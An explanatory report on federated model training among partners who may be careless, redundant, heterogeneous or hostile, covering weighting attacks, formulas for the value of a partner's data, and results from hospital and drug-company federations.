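# Benefits and Trade-offs of Federated Model Training Across Coalition Partners Who May Not Be Trusted

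## Federated training, coalitions and the ways a partner can be untrustworthy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several partners, usually without any of them handing the data over. Each partner trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for models trained on mobile phones, where messages and photographs are often too private or too bulky to upload. Hospitals, drug companies, banks and armed forces have since taken an interest because each holds part of the data that a good model needs and cannot easily get the rest. How much they gain depends on the other partners. A partner's data may be full of errors or repeat what everyone already has, and a partner may also want the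 shared model to fail.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, a small network for reading handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters, and a word-prediction model has almost five million. The training data are examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph of a road labelled "truck". A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Training uses the gradient to find the direction that reduces the average loss on a small batch of examples, then moves every parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this step thousands of times.

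Federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues proposed, spreads this work over rounds. At the start of round $t$ a server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to some or all of the partners. Partner $k$ starts from those parameters, makes one or more passes of ordinary training over its own $n_k$ examples, and returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference between what it received and what it returns is its update. The server then takes a weighted average,

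$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating partners hold between them, and the next round begins from the result. The general name for this combining step is aggregation.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two networks gives a bad model when the networks start from different random parameters, but a better model than either network when they start from the same parameters. This is why the server begins every round by sending out a common model. More local training per round saves a lot of communication. One of their digit-reading networks needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each partner computed a single gradient per round, but 20 rounds when each made five full passes over its data in small batches.

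If the partners report their example counts honestly, the weighted average of their losses equals the average loss over all their examples pooled together, so they are jointly solving the same problem they would solve with one combined data set. But each partner reports its own count $n_k$, so it can gain weight by overstating it. Suppose three partners hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, which gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the smallest reports 30,000, its weight rises to 0.77 and the other two weights fall to 0.15 and 0.08.

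Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested an extreme version of this lie. In one experiment, 100 partners held 60,000 images of digits between them, and a single attacker claimed to hold ten million. Accuracy quickly collapsed. Replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which are meant to limit the effect of extreme updates, did not prevent this, because both still weighted each partner by its declared size. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, describe weighting by size as still the most common rule. They tested a milder lie, in which one partner in 100 tripled its reported count and otherwise trained normally. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell by 2.58% under federated averaging and by somewhat more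 under three variants of it. That loss is modest, but in a coalition of three equal-sized partners, the same lie would raise the liar's weight from a third to three fifths.

The server has to trust partners for more than the count. *OPFL* (2026) points out that the server receives only the finished update, so a partner can skip the computation, resend an old gradient or invent one, and the result is hard to tell from honest work.

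### The United States, the United Kingdom and Kish

Much of the thinking about untrusted partners comes from the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a military research programme that brought together government, universities and industry in the US and the UK from 2016 to 2021. Its researchers often worked with an imagined coalition of the United States, the United Kingdom and a fictional state named Kish. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) describes the sort of operation they had in mind, a peacekeeping mission in which the partners station forces in adjacent regions of a disturbed area and each collects images, sound recordings and electromagnetic signatures in its own region. A model trained on this data might recognise vehicles by their noise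 or help to distinguish insurgents from civilians. Because the partners patrol different places, their data differ, and Barclay and colleagues expect a combined model to be significantly better as a result.

In 2018, Abu Jabal, Witherspoon and colleagues built a demonstration, described in *Self Generation of Policies for Training Data Curation*, with three partners: the US, the UK and Kish, which the other two trust less. In the first scenario, a human administrator writes a rule that accepts training data from the US and the UK and rejects everything from Kish. In the second, software decides separately for each class of data, so it might accept Kish's pictures of one type of object and reject its pictures of another, depending on how much the data would add and how far the US trusts the source. In the third, the software estimates each partner's trustworthiness from the quality of the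 data it offers, instead of using a fixed reputation. The first approach is the safest of the three, but it excludes any useful data that only Kish has.

The coalition can combine its data in two ways, which *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) calls data-sharing mode and model-sharing mode. In data-sharing mode, the UK and Kish send their training examples to the US, which has the computers and trains one model on all the data. In model-sharing mode, each country trains a model at home and sends it to a fusion server, also in the US, which combines the three models. Federated averaging belongs to model-sharing mode. Many authors would not count data-sharing mode as federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a broad survey of the field, defines the term so that raw data never leave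 their owner. The wider definition is useful here because a country deciding whether to accept Kish's help can consider both modes.

Where partners can pool their data, doing so is often simpler than federated training. *Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies* (Verma, Julier and Cirincione, 2018) lists five obstacles to pooling among the agencies of a single government: the size of the data, slow networks, legal restrictions, incomplete trust in how another agency will handle the material, and differences in quality and format. The obstacles are worse between states. Barclay and colleagues mention slow satellite links and the risk that a very sharp image will reveal the camera's quality and sometimes its location. A country may therefore be willing to let an ally benefit from its images but not see them.

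Civilian partners also face limits on sharing data. *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) explains that removing names from hospital records often fails to protect patients, because software can reconstruct a face from a three-dimensional head scan. European data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Act, strictly regulate transfers between organisations. *Federated Learning* (2023), a study of how organisations adopt the method, treats these rules as one of the main reasons to use it. Chip designers and manufacturers, the subject of *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), need to protect trade secrets.

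The bandwidth argument can be put in numbers. Let $N$ be the time it takes to send a body of data over the network divided by the time it takes to train on it, $A$ the number of agencies, and $M_r$ the size of the model relative to the data. If the agencies have equal computers and equal shares of the data, Verma, Julier and Cirincione calculate that model-sharing is faster than data-sharing by a factor of

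$$\frac{1+N}{\,1/A + M_r N\,}.$$

The numerator is the time to move all the data and then train on it in one place. The denominator is the time for the agencies to train in parallel and move only a model. With three agencies, $N=1$ and a model one hundredth the size of the data, the factor is almost six. However, the formula counts only one transfer of the model, while federated averaging moves it in every round. If the model is moved a hundred times, the second term in the denominator grows from 0.01 to 1 and the factor falls to 1.5. Federated training therefore saves time with large data sets and small models, but the saving is much less certain for large models that need many rounds.

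The two modes also differ in who can check the data. Someone who receives raw data can inspect it, relabel it and discard what seems wrong, but the owner has lost control of it; Rieke and colleagues call recalling shared data practically unenforceable. In model-sharing mode, the owner keeps control and can withdraw its data from further training, although updates can still leak some private information. However, nobody else can open the images on which the model does badly and find out why. This is awkward for a coalition with a doubtful member, because protecting Kish's secrets also keeps its partners from seeing its mistakes.

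Verma and colleagues write that federation increases the amount of training data, but that partners "may not be trusted to have data that is maintained with sufficient quality", and their data may be of too little value. They add that a recipient must also guard against a partner who introduces bad data on purpose. Trust in their account therefore covers more than loyalty, since an ally acting in good faith can still be untrustworthy in this sense by keeping sloppy records or offering nothing new.

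### A few known partners, or millions of phones

Most research on unreliable partners was developed for federations of phones, which differ from coalitions. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" federations, which may have up to ten billion members, from "cross-silo" federations, which typically have 2 to 100 organisations. In a typical cross-device system, the server selects between 50 and 5,000 phones for each round, and at least 5% of them are expected to drop out. The server has no identifiers for addressing individual phones and will probably not select the same one again during the task. An organisation in a cross-silo federation can be identified, is nearly always available and can take part in every round.

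When a partner's identity is known, the others can compare its contributions from month to month, sign an agreement with it, and exclude it if it cheats. Rieke and colleagues distinguish trusted federations, where an enforceable agreement binds everybody and removes most of the motive for sabotage, from non-trusted ones, which are too large for such an agreement and need technical protection. The coalition with Kish fits neither description. It is small enough for a treaty, but a treaty between states is hard to enforce, and Kish may have reasons to break it that a hospital would not have.

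Small coalitions also can't assume that attackers are a small minority, as large federations reasonably can. One bad phone among a million hardly matters if the weights are honest. Portnoy and colleagues, for instance, set their defence to withstand attackers making up 10% of the partners. In a coalition of three, one bad partner is a third of the membership and may hold more than a third of the data, and two are a majority. Results from simulations with 100 partners therefore need care when applied to three.

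### Careless, redundant, different and hostile partners

The right remedy depends on how a partner is untrustworthy. There are four kinds of untrustworthy partner, and a remedy that helps against one can be useless or harmful against another.

A careless partner supplies wrong examples unintentionally. Its annotators may label trucks as buses, or its sensors may be uncalibrated. The share of wrong examples in a data set is its noise rate. Carelessness can also distort the weights if a partner counts duplicates as separate examples and so overstates the size of its data set. The obvious remedies are to inspect the data, clean it and give the partner a lower weight, and a well-meaning partner has good reason to cooperate.

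A redundant partner supplies correct data that add little. If British and Kish cameras watch the same road, the second set of pictures shows few new vehicles. Verma and colleagues observe that when partners have collected the same good examples and differ only in their errors, pooling may bring no benefit. Weighting by size makes this slightly worse, because the road counts twice in the average and biases the model towards it. Security measures do not solve this problem. The recipient needs to estimate how much the data would add to what it already holds before spending money or bandwidth, or making concessions, to get them.

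An honest partner whose data differ from the others' is the hardest to judge. Its data are accurate but describe other terrain, equipment or people, which the literature calls heterogeneity. Avent and colleagues classify heterogeneity by what varies. Partners may see different things, as when only one of them encounters kangaroos. The same thing may also look different to different partners, as a parked car does under snow. The hardest case to resolve is when partners label identical inputs differently. If one army labels as "insurgent" the same armed men whom another labels "civilian", no single model can satisfy both, and each may need its own version.

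Even simple, honest differences between partners' data can seriously impair training. Verma, Julier and Cirincione divided a set of handwritten digits among ten simulated agencies. With a random split, federated averaging approached the 98.8% accuracy of a centrally trained model. When each agency held only one digit, averaging did very poorly. Passing a single model from agency to agency did even worse, because the model ended up labelling every picture as the last digit it had trained on and was right 10% of the time. Giving every agency 128 examples of each digit, about 2% of that digit's total, brought accuracy close to that of the random split. One digit per agency is an artificial extreme. In a less extreme test by McMahan and colleagues, where most partners held two digits each, the network still reached 99% accuracy but needed 229 rounds, compared with 20 on evenly mixed data. Heterogeneity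 calls for adjustments such as a small exchange of data, more rounds or partly separate models, rather than excluding the partner, which would remove the variety that made federation attractive.

A hostile partner may send anything to the server. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, or adversarial. The term also covers a loyal ally whose systems an enemy has broken into and a machine that malfunctions, since the server can rely on neither. An attacker can poison the training data or the update itself, aiming either to make the model fail generally or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The main difference between a hostile partner and a careless one is that the hostile partner can study the checks and adapt. Inspection that catches random mislabelling may miss errors designed to pass it, so the defence has to limit how much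 harm any one partner can do or verify what the partner did. A free-rider, which fakes updates to save computing costs, only partly fits this group because it does not want to break the model, and better incentives may be enough to stop it.

Verifying a partner's training can detect only some kinds of untrustworthy behavior. *OPFL* offers a way to audit whether a partner carried out the prescribed training, and explicitly does not address whether the partner's data are benign. A free-rider would fail that audit, but a saboteur who trained faithfully on poisoned images could pass it, as could a careless ally with bad labels.

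A real partner may fit several of these four descriptions at once, and the coalition may not know which ones apply. Kish could have cheap cameras, a stretch of coast that nobody else patrols, and an intelligence service with plans of its own. All three would make its updates differ from the American and British ones, and the fusion server could not identify the cause from the size of the difference alone. A rule that discards whichever update lies furthest from the others would stop some attacks by Kish, but it would also discard everything the coalition might have learned about that coast.

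## How much a partner's data adds to a model

Kish's data from its stretch of coast are valuable to the coalition if they contain correct examples that the other partners lack. Verma and colleagues turned this idea into two formulas and a rule for deciding whether to accept a partner's data. The formulas imply that a party with little data gains much more from federation than a party with a lot, and hospitals and drug companies that train models together have mostly found the same. However, the formulas count a wrong example as useless, when it can also harm the model.

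### Correct examples as coupons

Suppose a model has to learn which vehicle makes each of 1,000 distinguishable engine sounds. Each training example pairs one sound with one vehicle, and the noise rate $\nu$ is the fraction of examples with the wrong vehicle. A set of $Q$ examples then contains about $Q(1-\nu)$ correct ones.

Verma and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about someone who receives one random coupon at a time and wants a complete set. The correct examples are the coupons. If there are $D$ equally common sounds, a single correct example misses a particular sound with probability $1-1/D$, and all the correct examples miss it with probability

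$$\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)^{Q(1-\nu)} \approx e^{-Q(1-\nu)/D}.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the average share of sounds that the data cover. With 1,000 sounds, the first 980 correct examples cover about 62%, the next 980 raise coverage to 86%, and another 980 raise it to 95%. Each batch takes as much work to collect as the one before but adds less, because more of its examples repeat sounds the collector already has.

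Seeing every item in a set takes far longer than seeing most of them. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the expected number of draws needed to see all $D$ items as approximately $D \ln D + 0.577D$, which is about 7,500 for 1,000 items. Half of the items appear within about 700 draws, while the last missing one takes another 1,000 on average. A neural network needs at least this total on average, because it cannot distinguish an item it has never seen from one that does not occur.

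Partners can divide the work, so three who draw independently and share everything need about 2,500 draws each. *Collecting Coupons is Faster with Friends* (2021) analyses a related problem, in which collectors alternate between drawing coupons and meeting in random pairs to exchange them. Federated partners have an advantage over people who swap coupons, because a partner can share a copy of its data, or a model trained on it, and still keep the original.

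Verma and colleagues measure the result by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. If a model labels ten vehicles as trucks and eight of them are trucks, its precision is 80%. If 16 trucks went past in total, its recall is 50%. Drawing on Cirincione, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Security Issues for Distributed Fusion in Coalition Environments*, they approximate precision $p$ and set a limit on recall $r$:

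$$p \approx 1 - C_0\, e^{-2Q(1-\nu)}, \qquad r \le 1 - C_1\, e^{-Q(1-\nu)},$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are constants for the task. Both expressions approach 1 as the number of correct examples grows, and the 2 in the exponent makes precision approach it faster.

These formulas are better for comparing data sets than for predicting a model's score. Unlike the coverage formula above, they do not divide by $D$. If $Q$ were a plain count, 980 correct examples would leave an error term of only $e^{-980}$, and almost any model would be perfect. $Q$ therefore makes sense only relative to the size of the task. The recall formula also gives only an upper limit, so more correct examples make higher recall possible but do not guarantee it.

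### When an offer is worth accepting

Since both formulas depend only on $Q(1-\nu)$, a party benefits from an offer whenever the combined data contain more distinct correct examples than its own data do. Verma and colleagues express this with an overlap factor $k_i$. Party $i$ holds $Q_i$ examples, and all the partners' data together come to $k_iQ_i$ examples without duplicates. The factor is 1 when the others add nothing, and it rises to $\sum_j Q_j/Q_i$ when no two partners hold the same example. The noise rate of the combined data is at most

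$$\nu_{agg} = \frac{\sum_j \nu_j Q_j}{k_i Q_i},$$

which is the total number of wrong examples divided by the size of the combined set. Party $i$ should accept the data if

$$k_i(1-\nu_{agg}) > 1-\nu_i .$$

Multiplying both sides by $Q_i$ turns this into a comparison between the number of correct examples in the combined set and the number the party already has.

For example, the US holds 1,000 examples with a noise rate of 2%, so 980 are correct. Kish offers another 1,000 with a noise rate of 10%, so 900 are correct, but the US already has half of those. The other 450 bring the number of correct examples to 1,430. The combined set also has 120 wrong examples, for a total of 1,550, so $k$ is 1.55 and the noise rate is 7.7%. The left side of the condition is 1.43 and the right side is 0.98, so the US should accept Kish's data, even though the combined set is almost four times as noisy as its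 own.

If the US already has all 900 of Kish's correct examples, the combined set still contains 980 correct examples and 120 wrong ones. Now $k$ is 1.1, the noise rate is 10.9%, and both sides of the condition equal 0.98, so the US gains nothing. The US gains only if Kish's data adds correct examples that the US doesn't already have. Kish's data adds 450 correct examples and 100 errors in the first case, but only 100 errors in the second.

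The overlap factor matters when partners' data overlap more than chance would explain, as when two partners' cameras watch the same road. The coupon formula already allows for chance repeats, so removing them through the overlap factor as well would discount them twice. Where partners collect their data completely independently, Verma and colleagues just add up the sizes of the datasets.

The rule also gives equal weight to every new correct example, which understates what an unusual partner can offer. If a type of boat makes up one in 10,000 American sightings but one in 100 of Kish's, the chance that 1,000 examples include no such boat is 90% for American data and less than one in 20,000 for Kish's. Yet the rule counts a hundred new pictures of a common truck ten times as much as ten pictures of the boat, even though the model may already recognise the truck well.

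To use the rule, the US needs to know how many of Kish's examples are both new and correct. It can check this on a sample only in data-sharing mode. Value-of-information measures instead estimate how much a partner's data would change the result for a particular task, so they don't require this count.

### Wrong examples that mislead

When Kish offers nothing new, accepting its data raises the American noise rate from 2% to 10.9%, yet the formulas predict the same precision and recall as before. If 9,999 of Kish's 10,000 examples were wrong and one was both correct and new, the US would end up with 981 correct examples and 10,019 wrong ones, and the rule would still recommend accepting. Verma and colleagues would not apply the rule to this offer, because they limit it to partners whose data contain little noise, as the formulas assume. But the formulas do not show how much noise is too much.

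*Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of $k$-Monotone Functions* (2023) includes a version of the coupon collector's problem with wrong labels. A learner has to give one of two labels to each of several equally common inputs, and up to a share $\eta$ of the labels it sees are wrong, where $\eta$ is less than one eighth. If the learner collects several labelled copies of every input, its error will almost certainly be at most $5\eta$. Collecting more examples at the same noise rate does not lower this limit, because the wrong labels may all fall on the same few inputs, and extra examples would then repeat the mistake.

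In the first American example, this limit rises from 10% to 39% when the US accepts Kish's data. This is a worst case, and the actual error could be much lower. Even so, the 450 new correct examples come with a risk of greater error that the formulas of Verma and colleagues leave out.

Poisoning is harder still to fit into the formulas, because a hostile partner chooses its errors. The formulas can describe occasional, unrelated mistakes, but not the same mistake made repeatedly on purpose. Say the combined data contain ten recordings of a new military vehicle, and Kish has labelled six of them "civilian". The formulas predict an improvement because the data include four new correct examples, but a model trained on all ten would probably learn to classify the vehicle as civilian.

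### Diminishing returns

In the coupon formula, every extra batch of a given size removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Real models usually improve more slowly. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) draws on research showing that performance follows a power law in the number of training examples for images, language and sound. If the error is proportional to $q^{-0.3}$, where $q$ is the number of examples, doubling the data reduces the error by 19%, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data. Uneven data probably explain some of the slowness, since common inputs appear early and new rare ones keep appearing for a long time.

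The benefit of an offer therefore depends on how much data the recipient already has. On this curve, 450 new correct examples would reduce the error of a party's model by 11% if the party already had 980 examples, but by about 0.1% if it had 100,000.

A party can estimate its own curve before it negotiates by training on increasing fractions of its data and extrapolating. Mahmood and colleagues warn that small errors in fitting the curve can lead to massive over- or underestimates of the data required. If a party estimates an exponent of 0.3 but the true value is 0.25, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of ten. If the true value is 0.35, it takes about seven times as much. Their method estimates a range of possible requirements, then weighs the price of each example against the penalty for missing the target. In their tests, this roughly halved the chance of falling short.

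The method also handles several sources of data with different prices, so it suits a party that could either accept a partner's data or collect more of its own. Collecting data can be expensive. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that outlining the objects in 100,000 driving images could take 170 to 460 days of work. A curve fitted to a party's own data only predicts the effect of adding similar data, so a partner whose data is different could add more or less than the curve suggests.

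### Gains among hospitals

The size of a measured gain depends heavily on what researchers compare the federated model with. A hospital deciding whether to join wants to know how much better the federated model is than one it could train alone. Some of the best-known results compare the federated model with a public model instead, so part of the improvement comes from data the hospital already had.

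Two early medical federations, EXAM and FeTS, became standard examples. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan et al., 2021) describes EXAM, in which 20 hospitals used X-rays and medical records to train a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. FeTS was larger and had a harder task. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid et al., 2022) describes how hospitals on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and usually fatal brain cancer, on MRI scans. EXAM's hospitals could take their labels from medical records, but in FeTS experts had to draw each outline by following a detailed protocol, which left more room for mistakes.

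The FeTS study reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Six of those sites, with 590 patients, supplied only test data. The other data came from 49 hospitals and a public collection of 231 cases from 16 more sites. The study held back a fifth of the data from these 65 sites for validation.

Pati and colleagues scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. A model trained only on the public collection averaged 0.66. On the participating hospitals' validation data, the federated model improved on that model by 16% for the whole tumour and by 33% for the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery. At the six sites that did not take part in training, the improvements ranged from 15% to 27%. Hospitals with access to a shared model can therefore benefit from it without contributing to it.

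To test what large hospitals could achieve separately, Pati and colleagues had the four largest each continue training the public model on their own data, then combined the four models' predictions. The federated model was not significantly better than this combination. This suggests that four well-equipped cancer centres, each with more than 200 cases, could get much of the benefit without the other 45 hospitals. The test does not quite show what a hospital could do alone, because each model started from public data and the four models' predictions were combined.

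Extra data also stopped helping before the federation was complete. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, was much better than the public one. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases but was not significantly better than the intermediate one. One reason is that the intermediate model already disagreed with the experts no more than they disagreed with one another, so there was little improvement left to measure.

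*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared models trained on each hospital's own patients with federated models, using data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. It tested both on the same held-back patients and measured the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.06 for a neural network, 0.05 for a random forest, and only 0.002 for logistic regression, the simplest of the three models.

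Individual hospitals' results varied widely around these averages. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 with the random forest, but it had only about 17 patients to test on, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.09 to 0.63). The two largest hospitals did slightly but significantly better with their own neural networks and logistic regressions than with the federated ones. A hospital in Luziânia lost 0.09 with the federated neural network, which fitted its unusual data badly. For most hospitals, the difference was too uncertain to call a gain or a loss.

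How the hospitals combined their models also mattered. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and each hospital trained a share of the 550 trees in proportion to its number of patients. The server pooled the trees without averaging any parameters. On average, the resulting model beat the local one at 16 of the 21 hospitals, compared with nine for logistic regression. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that an unusual hospital does less damage by adding some odd trees to a forest than by shifting the averaged parameters that every hospital uses.

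### Gains among drug companies

Drug companies are competitors and guard their data closely, but ten of them trained models together in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. The models predicted how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) says the data came from decades of research by the ten companies. *MELLODDY* (2022), which presents the project's main results, reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. According to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog review by a chemist who took part in early discussions of the project, the companies jointly trained the part of the network that represents molecules, but each kept private the part that predicts the results of its own tests, so no company had to reveal what it was testing for.

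All ten companies improved slightly on their own models. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the gains at 4% for models that sort molecules into classes and 2% for models that predict a quantity. These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one, so a classifier that scored 0.70 out of 1 would reach about 0.71. *Paper comment* argues that even small improvements are worthwhile when a company uses the model to choose among very large numbers of compounds. Gains were noticeably larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by diminishing amounts, which *MELLODDY* calls "saturating return".

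As in Brazil, the biggest contributors benefited least. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." A learning curve predicts this, but it is awkward for a federation because the partner with the most data is usually the one the others most want to recruit.

Privacy measures can turn a large partner's small gain into a loss. In *Private Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Extracting Vaccine Adverse Event Mentions*, Kanani, Marathe and colleagues (2021) split public reports of vaccine side effects by manufacturer to simulate each company holding its own data. They trained a model to find mentions of side effects in the reports. Federation raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 37% over the companies' individual models.

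They then added random noise to each company's updates so that nobody, including the server's operator, could tell whether the company had trained on a particular report. The noise reduced the federated model's average score by 25% and left one company with a shared model 46% worse than the one it had trained alone. Companies with few reports still gained from joining because their individual models were poor. Training the noisy model further on each company's own reports brought the average score back to 25% above that of the individual models.

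A more recent federation reports much larger gains than MELLODDY did. In October 2025, five drug companies (AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda) announced that they would train OpenFold3 on their private data, as Science News reported in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein*. OpenFold3 is an open-source model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Apheris, which supplied the federated platform, writes in *A new operational standard for industrial federation* that the joint training took less than ten weeks.

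The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of high-quality predictions of how molecules meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share that placed the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The new model did better than every public one.

These figures compare the federated model with public models, so they don't measure how much of the improvement came from federation. Each company contributed several thousand structures, according to Apheris, and could presumably have improved OpenFold3 somewhat with those alone. MELLODDY's smaller gains are more informative on this point because they measure improvement over each company's own model. Drug companies seem to find the approach worthwhile. Four have since founded a larger network with Apheris, to which they contribute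 screening results and measurements of how strongly molecules bind, as well as structures.

Overlap between partners' data limits what such networks can achieve. In a commentary on a study by Schliephacke and colleagues, Apheris explains that adding molecules similar to those already in the training data does little to widen the range of molecules for which a model is reliable, and can give a false impression of broader coverage. Pooling also cannot fill gaps that all the partners share. The chemist Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data, and that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them than to build more complex federations. AstraZeneca has joined one such project, Ligand-AI.

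### Vetted partners and faulty data

The working federations chose their partners carefully, and the researchers assumed those partners would act in good faith. Pati and colleagues describe FeTS as a network of trusted sites that established one another's identity through personal communication. They gave every hospital the same labelling protocol, with pictures of frequent mistakes, and held sessions to explain it. Wichmann and colleagues assumed that the hospitals and the server were honest. Eli Lilly, which lets other companies use some of its models if they allow it to train on their data, interviews applicants about the rigour of their science. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies have applied and Lilly has accepted about 50. The gains in these federations are therefore evidence of what cooperative partners can achieve, but very little evidence of how a shared model would withstand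 an attack.

Even the vetted hospitals supplied some bad data. One FeTS participant, Site 48, had drawn faulty tumour outlines, which the organisers discovered only after training. During training they monitored the shared model's average score, so they could catch only errors serious enough to lower it. They found subtler errors afterwards by looking for hospitals where the model scored unusually badly. All this checking was manual, and tracing a problem to its source took a lot of coordination because the scans never left the hospitals.

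The faulty outlines did not noticeably harm the shared model. Pati and colleagues think this was because Site 48 had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the total from participating hospitals, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without the faulty outlines. Models can also perform well despite imperfect labels. Pati and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 20 neuroradiologists, who did not know the origin of the tumour outlines, rated a model's outlines higher on average than the expert-drawn reference labels.

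In a coalition of three countries, Kish might supply a third of the data, and if it were hostile, its errors would not be scattered ones that a model can learn to ignore. Kish's work would also be harder to check than Site 48's. Site 48 shared a small sample of its scans, and the organisers found errors in the outlines. Kish would have to agree to share a similar sample, and unless someone else picked the images, it could choose ones without mistakes.

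## Measuring the quality and value of what a partner offers

Before accepting data from Kish, the US would want to know how accurate the data are and how much they would improve its model. Verma and colleagues call these the quality and value of information. A recipient can only estimate them, usually by comparing the offer with data it already trusts. This works well for detecting random errors, but the recipient can mistake an unusual partner for a careless one, and the comparison is harder when partners share only models.

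### Quality and value as distances

Let $G$ be the ground truth, a perfect record of the environment, and let $I$ be a set of training data. Verma and colleagues define the quality of information as

$$QoI(I) = \Delta(I, G),$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart two bodies of information are. If $\Delta$ is the share of wrong labels, a data set with a noise rate of 10% has a QoI of 0.1, whatever anyone uses it for.

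Value depends on the task $A$ and on what the recipient already has. If $a(I)$ is the model that results from training on $I$, the value of some new data $J$ is

$$VoI(J \mid I, A) = \delta\big(a(J+I),\, a(I)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a distance between two results, such as the share of test recordings on which the two models give different answers.

This measure can rate noisy data above accurate data. If Kish offers 900 perfectly labelled recordings of trucks that the American model already recognises, the model's answers stay the same, so the recordings have no value. Suppose instead that the US has no recordings of a certain patrol boat, and Kish offers 100 but has mislabelled 30 of them as various other vessels. A model trained on them would probably still learn to recognise the boat, because 70 labels agree and the wrong ones are scattered.

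QoI is a distance from the truth, so a lower number is better, yet Verma and colleagues also give a rule that accepts data whose QoI is above a threshold. That rule makes sense only with a score that rises with accuracy, such as one minus the noise rate. The definition of VoI is more seriously flawed because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the American model correctly identifies 90 of 100 test recordings, Kish's data might change ten answers by correcting every mistake or by spoiling ten correct answers. The VoI is 0.1 in both cases, but accuracy rises to 100% in one and falls to 80% in the other. Poisoned data that damages the model would therefore get a high VoI. To avoid this, the recipient has to measure the change in accuracy, precision or recall on test examples whose answers it knows.

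### The data curator

Verma, Calo and colleagues (2018), in *Self Generating Policies for Training Data Curation in Coalition Environments*, proposed a program, called a data curator, that would write its own rules for accepting partners' data. People describe the kinds of partners and services it may encounter and supply templates for the rules, and the curator fills in the details. It writes new rules when circumstances change, such as when a partner joins or offers new data. One template accepts examples with a particular label from any source above a trust threshold. Another sets thresholds for quality and value.

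The curator estimates quality by checking whether an offer is consistent with data it has already accepted as safe, how evenly the offer covers the classes, and how many independent examples it adds. Only the consistency check bears directly on accuracy. The other two relate more to value, since an accurate data set can still be unbalanced or redundant.

In the demonstration by Abu Jabal and colleagues, the curator calculated the accuracy and F1 score of the resulting model even when a human rule excluded Kish, to show the effect of using only American and British data. When the curator wrote rules for each class, it accepted all American data by default and estimated the value of the rest from the number of examples each country had in each class. When it assessed quality on the fly, it also tested how the offered data affected the F1 score, and accepted a class only if the score rose by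 more than a set percentage. Because the score had to rise, this test would reject data that visibly harmed the model.

The published description gives no scores for the three scenarios, and DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan 2018 Summary of Accomplishments* (2020) reports none for the curator either. The demonstration therefore shows that software can write such rules, but provides no evidence that they produce a better model than excluding Kish would.

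Testing the F1 score also takes a lot of computing, because each candidate selection of data requires training a new model. With ten classes from each of two partners, there are over a million possible selections. *Managing Training Data from Untrusted Partners Using Self-generating Policies* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) lists assessing subsets quickly as one of the challenges for a curator. Another challenge is the order in which offers arrive. If the UK and Kish offer similar photographs, the first offer raises the score and the second appears to add nothing.

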